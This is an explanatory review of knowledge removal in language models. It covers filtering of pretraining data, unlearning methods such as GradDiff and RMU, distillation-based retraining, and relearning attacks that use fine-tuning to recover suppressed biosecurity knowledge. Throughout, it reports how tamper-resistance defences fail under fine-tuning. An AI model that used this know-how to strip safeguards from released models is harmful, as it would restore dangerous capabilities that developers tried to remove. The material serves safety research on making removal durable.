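# Partial retraining and the robustness of knowledge removal in language models

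## What is removed knowledge, and how are compute and robustness measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its abilities come from its training text, which usually contains material the developer would rather leave out, such as private records, copyrighted books, or laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Knowledge removal is the attempt to produce a model that lacks one such body of knowledge but keeps everything else.

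A developer can remove the relevant documents from the data before training begins. If the model already exists, the developer can retrain it, fully or partially, or suppress the knowledge with brief extra training. Suppression takes very little compute but is easily reversed. Full retraining is much more robust, but takes about as much compute as training the original model. Partial retraining falls between the two, and the main question is how much robustness it adds per unit of compute. Answering that requires a definition of "removed" and a way to measure both robustness and compute.

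### From training text to weights

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into a prediction. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text split into tokens (words or parts of words), compares the model's probabilities for each next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, called the loss. This process spreads facts across many weights that also store other facts, so nobody can simply find a single fact and delete it.

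Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, and it uses a very large, general body of text. Many developers end it with an annealing phase, also called mid-training, which uses a larger share of selected, higher-quality data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a study of filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, used 500 billion tokens of general text followed by 50 billion annealing tokens. Fine-tuning then continues the same process of small corrections on a much smaller set of examples, chosen for a purpose such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

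Data filtering acts before any of this, by removing documents or tokens about a topic so that the model never trains on them. Unlearning acts afterwards. It is fine-tuning with two sets of examples, a forget set that shows what the model should lose and a retain set that shows what it should keep. One common version, gradient difference, minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain

so that each update makes the model worse at predicting the forget set while holding its predictions on the retain set steady. This is quick. In the experiments of Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the unlearning runs on small purpose-built models lasted between 10 and 500 steps.

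Distillation is another way to train, and partial retraining leans on it heavily. A student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. Ordinary pretraining gives the student one right answer per position, the token that came next in the text. In distillation, as Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set it out, the teacher's whole probability distribution takes the place of that single answer. In its simplest form the loss at each position is

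L = −Σ p_teacher(a) × log p_student(a)

summed over every token a in the vocabulary. The student sees what the teacher would output and never touches the teacher's weights.

Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" means. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for a strict guarantee that, given training data D and an exactly specified forget set F within it, the altered model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained on D without F. By that standard, much of what the literature calls unlearning is suppression, editing or refusal. Safety researchers mostly use a looser definition, as Lee and colleagues do, in which the forget set is a curated sample of an unwanted capability and need not match any particular subset of the training data. This suits developers worried about weapons knowledge, who want to remove the capability but have no list of every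 document that contributed to it. But the looser definition doesn't supply a retrained model to compare against, so researchers need another way to judge whether removal succeeded.

### Hidden or absent

A model that fails a set of virology questions may lack the answers, or its weights may still contain them even though later training stops the model from retrieving them. The two cases can look identical if we only see the model's outputs.

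Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the difference an exact form. Take a fact nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y stand for the answer, θ for the trained weights, and U for the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Put plainly, if the true date had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so researchers fall back on trying to get the knowledge out.

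The mildest way to try to recover removed knowledge is with prompts alone. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes knowledge as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger recovers it with no change to the weights, and as erased otherwise. By this definition, standard unlearning methods erase knowledge, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. The criterion may be enough for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers and cannot fine-tune. It is too weak for an open-weight model, because the developer has published the parameters and anyone can train them further.

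In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the treated model on the forget set and measures how fast the capability returns. If the weights still hold the knowledge, a little training should restore access to it and performance should jump. If the knowledge is gone, the model has to learn the material from the examples, which takes longer. Robustness is how little of the capability returns under a test of a stated size.

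Deeb and Roger point out the weakness in this reasoning. If a capability returns after 200 steps, we cannot tell without a baseline whether that is fast or slow, or whether the knowledge was hidden or absent. A method might also score well without removing anything, by slowing fine-tuning in general.

For their own test, they divide a collection of independent facts into five parts, apply unlearning to all of them, retrain the model on four parts (628 facts) and question it on the fifth (157 facts). Because the facts in the four parts don't help the model guess those in the fifth, correct answers there must come from what the weights already held. On knowledge from pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method they tried, at settings that kept general performance nearly intact. But the test requires independent facts, and a skill like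 multiplication can't be divided into them.

The other approach is to train a comparison model that never learned the unwanted capability. Lee and colleagues compare three kinds of model. The reference model is the original, with both the wanted and the unwanted capabilities. The treated model is the original after a removal method has been applied. The filtered baseline, which they call the oracle, is trained from scratch on the same data minus everything about the unwanted capability. It has no hidden knowledge to recover, so its relearning curve shows how quickly a model learns the material for the first time. A treated model that relearns no faster than the oracle has passed about the hardest test currently in use.

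A baseline model trained on filtered data may still learn from unwanted material that the filter misses. Lee and colleagues could filter almost perfectly because their unwanted capabilities were Korean text, in a model otherwise trained on English, and multiplication and division, in a model also taught to add and subtract. Biology is harder to separate from the rest of science. A lower score is also not always a sign of better removal. Yoon and colleagues note that a model that never saw the forget set may still give partly correct answers, while a model that refuses every question can score lower than any model retrained without that set.

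A test of recovery must also check that the restored outputs are correct. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines small networks trained to stop reporting one feature of their input, and requires a recovered detector to distinguish inputs with the feature from inputs without it. In one group of these networks, restoring a single saved setting brought detection back. Another patch, which took the absolute value of the suppressed score, failed on inputs that lacked the feature. For language models, the equivalent check is accuracy on held-out questions, because fine-tuning can make a model more likely to answer without making its answers correct.

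A model's willingness to comply with harmful requests is a propensity, meaning something it tends to do. Its knowledge is what it is able to answer correctly, whether or not it does. Training a model to refuse changes the propensity but may leave the knowledge intact.

### Counting compute

Researchers measure the cost of training in arithmetic operations. The usual estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

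compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The forward pass, which makes a prediction, accounts for 2 of the 6: roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, accounts for the other 4. It computes how the loss depends on the parameters and how it depends on the model's intermediate values, and each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass. The estimate leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put that omission at typically under 10% for the models it covered. The factor of 6 is still in use, for instance in *ScAn-Bench* (2026).

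For the models of O’Brien and colleagues, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, the rule gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

Their largest relearning test fine-tuned such a model on 305 million tokens of biology text, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is 0.055% of the compute used for pretraining, or about one part in 1,800. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 264 days for the pretraining run and three and a half hours for the test. The percentage is more reliable than either total because the factor of 6 and the parameter count cancel, leaving only the ratio of tokens.

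An attacker's compute is therefore tiny compared with the developer's. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for more steps than any of the earlier studies they compared, but they acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount in absolute terms. A claim of robustness means little unless it states how much training the attack used. Comparing studies also requires knowing how much pretraining each model had. Lee and colleagues used about 8 million tokens in their language test, far fewer than the 305 million O'Brien and colleagues used, but their filtered baseline had been trained on only 1 billion tokens. Their test was therefore larger relative to pretraining, at about 0.8%.

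### Robustness share and compute fraction

Lee and colleagues turn durability and cost into two ratios. The first can go by the name of robustness share:

robustness share = (P_method − P_unlearning) / (P_filtered − P_unlearning)

P is performance on the unwanted capability after the relearning test, measured for the method in question, for unlearning alone, and for the filtered baseline. A share of 0 means the method did no better than unlearning alone, and a share of 1 means it matched the filtered baseline. The formula works whether P is an accuracy (low values mean robust removal) or a loss (high values mean robust removal), because the numerator and denominator change sign together.

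The second is the compute fraction:

compute fraction = training steps of the method / training steps of the filtered baseline

Suppose that after a relearning test of fixed size, a model with unlearning alone answers 70% of the forbidden questions, the filtered baseline answers 30%, and a model treated by some partial method answers 40%. The robustness share is (40 − 70) / (30 − 70) = 0.75. If the filtered baseline took 100,000 training steps and the partial method took 50,000, the compute fraction is 0.5. The partial method therefore achieves three quarters of the baseline's robustness gain over unlearning alone, with half the training steps.

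If the tester in the invented case fine-tunes for much longer, until the three models score 72%, 60% and 66%, the share falls to 0.5 even though the method has not changed. With enough fine-tuning, every model learns the material, so the gap in the denominator closes and the ratio becomes mostly noise. A badly tuned attack can also distort the result, so Lee and colleagues run each test at ten learning rates (which set the size of each correction) and keep the result most favourable to the attacker.

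Neither ratio measures how well the model keeps the capabilities it is meant to retain. A network with random weights has none of those capabilities, yet it would resist relearning very well and take no compute to make. A robustness share should therefore be reported with a retain score, which measures the capabilities kept, and two methods are comparable only when their retain scores are close.

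Steps are also a rough proxy for compute. Distillation requires a forward pass through the teacher as well as the usual training computation on the student, so with models of equal size it takes about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. Batch sizes can differ too. According to the settings Lee and colleagues list, a distillation step in their arithmetic experiments processed as much text as a pretraining step, so it took about a third more compute. In their language experiments, it processed only 60% as much text and took about a fifth less compute. A compute fraction of 0.6 measured in steps would then be roughly 0.8 in operations for arithmetic and 0.48 for language. Corrections of that size could change a close comparison but would hardly change the overall pattern of results.

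### Three senses of "partial"

An intervention can be partial in that it uses only a fraction of the compute needed for full retraining. Lee and colleagues propose UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages weights across the whole network of an unlearned model by a chosen amount, then repairs them by distillation. More damage takes longer to repair, so the developer can limit the damage and use much less compute than a full retrain.

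Retraining can be partial in that it covers only part of the training run. For example, a developer might filter only the data used in annealing, the final phase. In the runs of O'Brien and colleagues, that phase accounts for 50 of 550 billion tokens, so someone with a checkpoint saved just before it could redo it for about 9% of the compute of the whole run. Doing so may or may not remove anything the model learned from the first 500 billion tokens.

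Retraining can also be partial in the data or the parameters it changes. The stricter filter of O'Brien and colleagues dropped only 8.42% of the pretraining documents, but the filtered models still trained on the full 550 billion tokens and so needed the compute of a full pretraining run. Some unlearning methods, by contrast, finish within a few hundred steps and work on the internal activity of only a few of the model's layers.

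## Why does unlearning by brief fine-tuning come undone?

Brief fine-tuning changes a model's outputs far more than it changes the weights. In their language experiments, Lee and colleagues ran two standard unlearning methods for only 100 steps, on at most 820,000 tokens from each of the forget and retain sets. That is less than a thousandth of the text used to train the filtered baseline. Afterwards the model predicted Korean no better than chance, but in a short relearning test it regained the ability much faster than the baseline could acquire it.

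### Three ways to suppress a capability

Gradient difference (GradDiff), entropy maximisation (MaxEnt) and representation misdirection (RMU) each minimise the sum of a forget term and a retain term. They differ mainly in the forget term, which in GradDiff is −L_forget, the ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss grows without limit as p shrinks towards zero. GradDiff can therefore always lower its total by making the model worse on the forget set. In the Korean experiment, it raised the average loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 5.08. A model that guessed evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in this vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5.

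MaxEnt aims for that even guess:

L = L_uniform + L_retain

L_uniform is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It reaches zero when the model assigns equal probability to all tokens, so this method has a natural stopping point. The loss on Korean settled at 12.4 and the loss on English at 4.99. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt cut accuracy from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction.

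RMU works inside the model. At a chosen layer, each token produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use as their input. In the form given by Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, the loss is

L = mean over forget tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖² + α × mean over retain tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here h_new and h_old are the activations of the treated model and of a frozen copy of the original, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push along u, and α weights the retain term. On forget text, the later layers therefore receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the question. RMU had the worst trade-off of the three in the arithmetic experiment. It brought multiplication and division down to 6.8%, but addition and subtraction also fell, to 62%.

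The speed of these changes is a first hint that little has been removed from the weights. On arithmetic, GradDiff ran for only 10 steps. Accuracy on multiplication and division was still 83% at a learning rate of 7 millionths, but only 1.5% at 8 millionths, where accuracy on addition and subtraction was 81.5%. The reference model had needed 1,000 training steps to learn the skill, so it looks more like GradDiff blocked access to the skill than erased it.

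### Copying a model that never learned

These methods may aim at the wrong target, since a model never trained on Korean would not behave like one with scrambled activations. Lee and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a model to match the filtered baseline's outputs, the best target available.

In the language setting, the reference model had 100 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The baseline had the same architecture and trained on the English alone. In the arithmetic setting, the models had 300 million parameters. The reference model trained for 1,000 steps on equations and word problems covering all four operations, mixed with general English text. The baseline trained for the same number of steps, with more English text in place of the multiplication and division.

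Lee and colleagues then trained two students to reproduce the baseline's output probabilities, with KL divergence as the loss. One student started as the reference model and the other from random weights. They trained both on the full data mixture, including Korean and multiplication, so the students also learned how the baseline responds to material it had never trained on. In both settings the divergence fell towards zero.

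Finally, they fine-tuned the two students and the baseline on the forget set for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates. This took about 8 million tokens in the language setting and 2 million in the arithmetic setting, where most of the mixture was English text. The student that had started as the reference model relearned quickly, while the one that had started from random weights relearned at close to the baseline's pace. The gap appeared at every learning rate in both settings.

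The two students had the same teacher, data and loss, and differed only in their starting weights. The fast relearning must therefore come from something in the reference model's weights that survived the matching. It cannot come from the baseline's outputs, because the randomly initialized student was trained on the same outputs and relearned slowly. Both students matched the baseline closely but not perfectly, and only on text like the training data, so these limits do not explain why one relearned faster.

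These are small models with an unusually clean split between wanted and unwanted skills. These limits matter little for the conclusion that matching behaviour does not make the weights equivalent, because one clear counterexample is enough. The experiment also made unlearning easier by providing a filtered baseline to copy. Real developers have no such baseline, and if they did, they would not need to unlearn anything.

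An invented network with two weights shows how two models can agree on every output and still learn at different speeds. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so for an input of 1 its output is a × b. In network A, a = 5 and b = 0. In network B, a = 0.1 and b = 0. Both output zero for every input. Now take one training step of size η towards a target y, using the loss ½(y − ab)². The step changes b by ηay and leaves a alone, so the new output is

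a × ηay = ηa²y

A single step changes the output by 25ηy in network A and by 0.01ηy in network B. The change is 2,500 times as large in network A because setting b to zero made the output zero but left the large weight a in place.

The example shows that knowledge can be removed, as defined by mutual information, and still be relearned quickly. If the answer was stored only in b, setting b to zero destroys it completely and leaves no information about it in the remaining weights, yet network A still relearns it fast. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reaches the more general conclusion that zero mutual information at release cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery, and that a guarantee must also constrain how the weights move during the attack. The fast student in the oracle-matching experiment may therefore have kept stored knowledge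 of Korean, or only machinery that makes Korean easy to learn, and a different kind of test is needed to tell which.

### Recovery in larger models

Deeb and Roger's test, built from independent facts, can separate the two. They recovered at least 88%, mainly in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which means that most of the facts themselves were still in the weights.

Retraining restored high accuracy on the forgotten facts even after Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, the level of random guessing among four choices. This suggests that the retain term is not what keeps unlearning from working. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a model released by RMU's inventors, so a poor reimplementation cannot explain the result.

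In another experiment, the researchers controlled where the knowledge was stored. They taught a model invented birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze the first half, so that the layers that had learned the dates could not change, and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the targeted birthdays back to 83%.

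Deeb and Roger found one exception, for facts taught by ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a model on birthdays and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it remained high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so a rate this low is little evidence of stored knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the finding casts doubt on TOFU, a common benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on facts about fictitious authors and then try to remove those facts. A method that scores well on TOFU may not work as well on knowledge learned in pretraining.

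Even on TOFU, newer methods fall short. *BLADE* (2026) reports that one pass over the forget set weakened both its own method and the competing method it tested, on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed relearning more than three older methods did, but less than retraining without the forget set did.

Recent tests of unlearning knowledge from pretraining mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security. Tian and Zhou fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on small numbers of examples from the forget set. After 10 examples, the model unlearned with RMU answered 48% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 65% for the original model. A model trained to prefer refusals reached 55%.

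*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that models unlearned by representation misdirection recovered fully after fine-tuning on a small number of forget-set or related examples. Recovery tests aimed at biology also restored some knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology text contains no information about computer intrusion, so this result, like that of Deeb and Roger, suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights and that the same mechanism suppressed it in both subjects.

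Low recovery does not always show that unlearning worked. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with a modest amount of relearning on WMDP. RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy and a variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30. Some of the versions that regained little had barely changed during unlearning, so they had nothing to regain. Others had collapsed in their general behaviour. Deeb and Roger, however, recovered facts from a badly damaged RMU model. The size of the two tests may explain the difference.

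Some developers of new unlearning methods no longer claim that these resist fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces a method meant to do little damage to a model's other abilities, and reports that the method does not withstand fine-tuning of all the weights. The developer can save the weight change that did the unlearning and apply it again after someone fine-tunes the model. This could help a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers, but not one that releases a model's weights, because users have no reason to reapply the change.

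### Do the weights stay too close to the original?

The leading explanation is that unlearning leaves the model near its starting point in weight space, the space with one dimension for each weight, so relearning only has to move it a short distance back. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison.

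Siddiqui and colleagues used 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes as their main forget set. They chose unusual ones because a model recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture, so its accuracy on typical pictures wouldn't show whether it had forgotten them. A classifier retrained without the 500 pictures got just under half of them right, and several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level. They then fine-tuned every model on the retain set alone, which contains none of the 500 pictures. The retrained classifier's accuracy on those pictures stayed near 50%, while many of the unlearned models returned to nearly 100%.

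To find out what distinguished the methods, they measured the straight-line distance between the original weights θ and the unlearned weights θ′:

distance = √ Σ (θ_i − θ′_i)²

The unlearning methods that retraining undid most easily had changed the weights least. One was circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set away from its original pattern. Methods that also shrank the weights during fine-tuning changed them more and held up better under retraining.

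A second measurement was accuracy along the straight line from the original model's weights θ to another model's weights θ′, (1 − λ)θ + λθ′, as λ runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original and the retrained classifier, so the two lay in separate regions with a barrier between them. There was no such barrier between the original and a model treated with SCRUB, one of the vulnerable methods.

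This correlation could have many causes, so experiments that deliberately move the weights provide more persuasive evidence. Siddiqui and colleagues added random noise to all the weights and then repaired the model on the retain set. A second method directly rewarded distance from the original model during training. Both methods resisted relearning much better than older ones. A third method built a barrier without moving the weights very far, and it worked less well, which suggests that distance predicts resistance to relearning better than the barrier does.

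The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found a similar trade-off with a different technique, a penalty on what it calls spurious unlearning neurons. A weak penalty left the model highly vulnerable to attack. Raising the penalty a hundredfold made the model less vulnerable, but accuracy on questions outside the retain set began to fall.

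The distance the weights move cannot be the whole cause, however. If we swap two units in a hidden layer along with all their connections, the weights may move a long way, but the network computes exactly the same function and relearns exactly as fast. To slow relearning, the move has to break the structure that made the old capability easy to restore. Adding random noise to the weights breaks some of that structure, and so does starting again from random weights. The oracle-matching result fits this account, although the experiment compared starting points and did not test distance directly.

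The evidence for language models is thinner and less settled. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that robustness depends on a gap in alignment between the forget and retain sets, and that distance in weight space does not predict it on its own. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) separates activations into dominant and minor components, and finds that unlearning's changes to the dominant components are much easier to reverse. Its method acts on the minor components, and it reports less recovery than existing methods on WMDP and on a set of historical dates. Distance could still matter under both accounts, since a short move through weight space may change only the easily reversed parts.

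Image classifiers and language models also differ in what triggers recovery. Fine-tuning on retained pictures alone brought back the forgotten aeroplanes, but in *Beyond Forgetting* fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring back the removed knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues were removing the effect of particular pictures, a narrower goal than removing a subject such as virology. Their experiments are good evidence that distance matters in small classifiers. They also make it plausible that distance matters in large language models, but this still needs a test of the same kind at scale.

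### Methods that claim to last

Several groups have tried to make fine-tuning itself remove knowledge durably. The best-known early attempt, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) claimed that its safeguards survived thousands of fine-tuning steps, a serious test in terms of length.

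TAR did not resist every kind of attack. Deeb and Roger point out that the TAR experiments showed a weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. Lee and colleagues could not find settings for TAR that kept reasonable performance on the retain set in the time they spent. In the image classifiers of Siddiqui and colleagues, TAR did not make the earlier unlearning any more resistant, though TAR's designers built it for language models.

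Fine-tuning can also undo RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal activity on harmful text. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a RepNoise model supplied by the method's developers, trying a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the untreated model. Lee and colleagues likewise found that RepNoise lost much of its advantage under stronger relearning, as did SAM, a method that looks for weights where small changes have little effect.

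Newer methods have mostly been tested against less fine-tuning than TAR was. Tian and Zhou look for the attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) most involved in harmful answers, and train the model to stay unlearned while they disturb those heads. They report that this beats older methods on WMDP after fine-tuning on up to 50 examples. These examples come from the forget set, which should make the test harder to pass than one using the unrelated data their introduction warns about. But even at 2,000 tokens each, 50 examples total only 100,000 tokens, about one three-thousandth of the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used.

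*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) uses a larger test on WMDP, with 150 updates of 16 examples each. That makes 2,400 examples, or under 5 million tokens on the same generous assumption. The defence takes 80 updates, so the attacker gets less than twice as many as the defender. The WMDP attack also uses a single learning rate. On TOFU, the researchers choose the attack's learning rate on an undefended model and use it against every defence. This makes the comparison between defences fair, but an attacker would tune the rate against the defended model.

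Other work deliberately moves the model away from its original weights. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes the current weights with random ones, which moves the model back towards an untrained state. This is a sensible response to the weight-distance account, but it carries the same risk of damaging everything else the model knows. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about defences against fine-tuning more broadly.

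The forget term in GradDiff can still be useful. It raises the loss on unwanted text, as does plain gradient ascent, which *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) applied at intervals throughout pretraining on a filtered corpus. This made medical knowledge harder to acquire by fine-tuning than it was after filtering alone or after unlearning at the end. The model in this setup never learned the filtered material, so gradient ascent had no fully formed capability to hide.

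## What does filtering the whole pretraining run achieve, and at what cost?

Researchers have so far used models trained from scratch on filtered data as the benchmark for other methods. The main evidence on how well such models resist relearning comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text on dangerous biology, then tried to teach the filtered models the omitted material.

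### Building the filter

The unfiltered data contained 410 million web documents for pretraining and 89 million documents for annealing. Half of the annealing text was more web pages, and the rest was mainly scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and examples of instructions and answers. Running a language model over every document would take a lot of compute, so the filter starts with a simple keyword check and uses a model only on the documents that the check flags.

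To build the keyword list, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on subjects related to biological threats. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms. The 91.58% of pretraining documents that contain fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus without further checks.

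The second stage is a text classifier fine-tuned from ModernBERT-Large, a small model. Its 198,184 training examples included scientific papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same facts in another form. It scores each chunk of a flagged document from 0 to 1 and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a threshold low enough to remove most doubtful documents.

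The keyword list caught 98% of the threat-related documents in a test set that included ordinary web documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. The classifier can restore some of the documents flagged by mistake. In the annealing data, it approved almost half of all the documents the list had flagged.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly compare two filters. The strong filter uses keywords alone in both phases and removes 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way but adds the classifier in annealing, where it removes only 4.96% of the documents. The filtered runs train twice on a little of their remaining data to match the unfiltered run's number of training tokens.

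### What the filter costs

The most compute-intensive version, with both stages in both phases, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train the model. (The training figure is higher than the usual estimate would give because the program recomputed some intermediate values to save memory.) The weak filter took 0.61%, and the strong filter should take even less because it needs no classifier.

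About half of the 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations went into generating synthetic text. Running the classifier over the flagged documents took about 0.25% of the training compute. The number of operations doesn't depend on the size of the model being trained, so for a model ten times as large trained on the same data, the total would fall below 0.1% of the training compute.

The filter's overhead looks larger when measured in hardware time. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 processors, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, which is 18% of the about 15,600 that a training run took. The processors probably sat idle for much of the time while the filter ran, since the keyword stage doesn't use them, so a developer could presumably reduce the figure.

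All these percentages assume that the developer filters before training. With an unfiltered model already in hand, the compute fraction is 1.

### What the filtered models know

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with the biology questions of WMDP. Models can often answer the original questions correctly without reading them. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three large models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answers. Removing the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way left 868. A second version, with 1,076 questions, uses the cloze format, in which the model never sees the list of options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusted for length, and counts the most probable as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

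| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU (broad exam) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
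| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Every filter lowered the cloze score to about the level of guessing and the multiple-choice score by 6 to 9 points. The filters are hard to tell apart because, with 868 questions, chance alone moves a score by about 1.6 points, which is more than the gap between the strong and weak filters on multiple choice.

The general scores suggest that the classifier is worth having, since the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by almost nothing. The weakly filtered model had a higher average than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the unfiltered model scored 47.08%. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.87% on LAMBADA, and using that score would remove most of the difference.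 The higher average is therefore not evidence that filtering improves a model.

Filtering might also lower scores just by removing multiple-choice exercises, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both gained about 2 points on the biology questions, so the gap between them remained.

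The unfiltered model had learned fairly little to begin with. On the same 868 questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 65%. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the full benchmark, and used the rest of their budget for more filtering experiments. Longer training would teach an unfiltered model more, but it would also expose a filtered model to more of the text the filter missed.

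### Teaching the models what they missed

The 305-million-token relearning test ran for up to 10,000 steps and used the collection of papers from which the WMDP questions came, so the fine-tuning text was about as relevant as it could be. O'Brien and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had rejected most confidently. These documents restored less knowledge than the same number of tokens from the papers, but the researchers expect the gap to narrow for someone who had everything the filter removed.

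For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a relative of RMU, to the unfiltered model. In a second version they added latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the suppressed behaviour and then trains against it. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning best, and the researchers reported more than a tenfold advantage over existing post-training defences. Under a separate attack on internal activity, the version with latent adversarial training did better on multiple-choice questions, while the filtered models did better on cloze questions.

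The methods differed even more after harmless fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a user with no interest in biology might. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. In *Beyond Forgetting*, RMU withstood fine-tuning on unrelated text, so this weakness may not affect every method that scrambles activations. It is serious for an open-weight model because the safeguard can disappear without anyone attacking it.

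The test is limited because the paper reports only one learning rate for these fine-tuning runs, whereas Lee and colleagues tried ten. A better-tuned attack might recover more from the filtered models. It would probably recover more from the others too, so the models' ranking is more certain than their absolute robustness.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by adding false biology to the annealing data. They used a language model to rewrite the threat-related papers with wrong facts. One version made subtle changes, while the other changed so much that the text became partly nonsense. Neither version convincingly improved on filtering alone, and both sometimes raised the trained model's score. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit patterns in the questions.

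### What a filtered model can still do

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of one paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this. But when the models were fine-tuned and also given the abstract, none of the defences worked, alone or combined.

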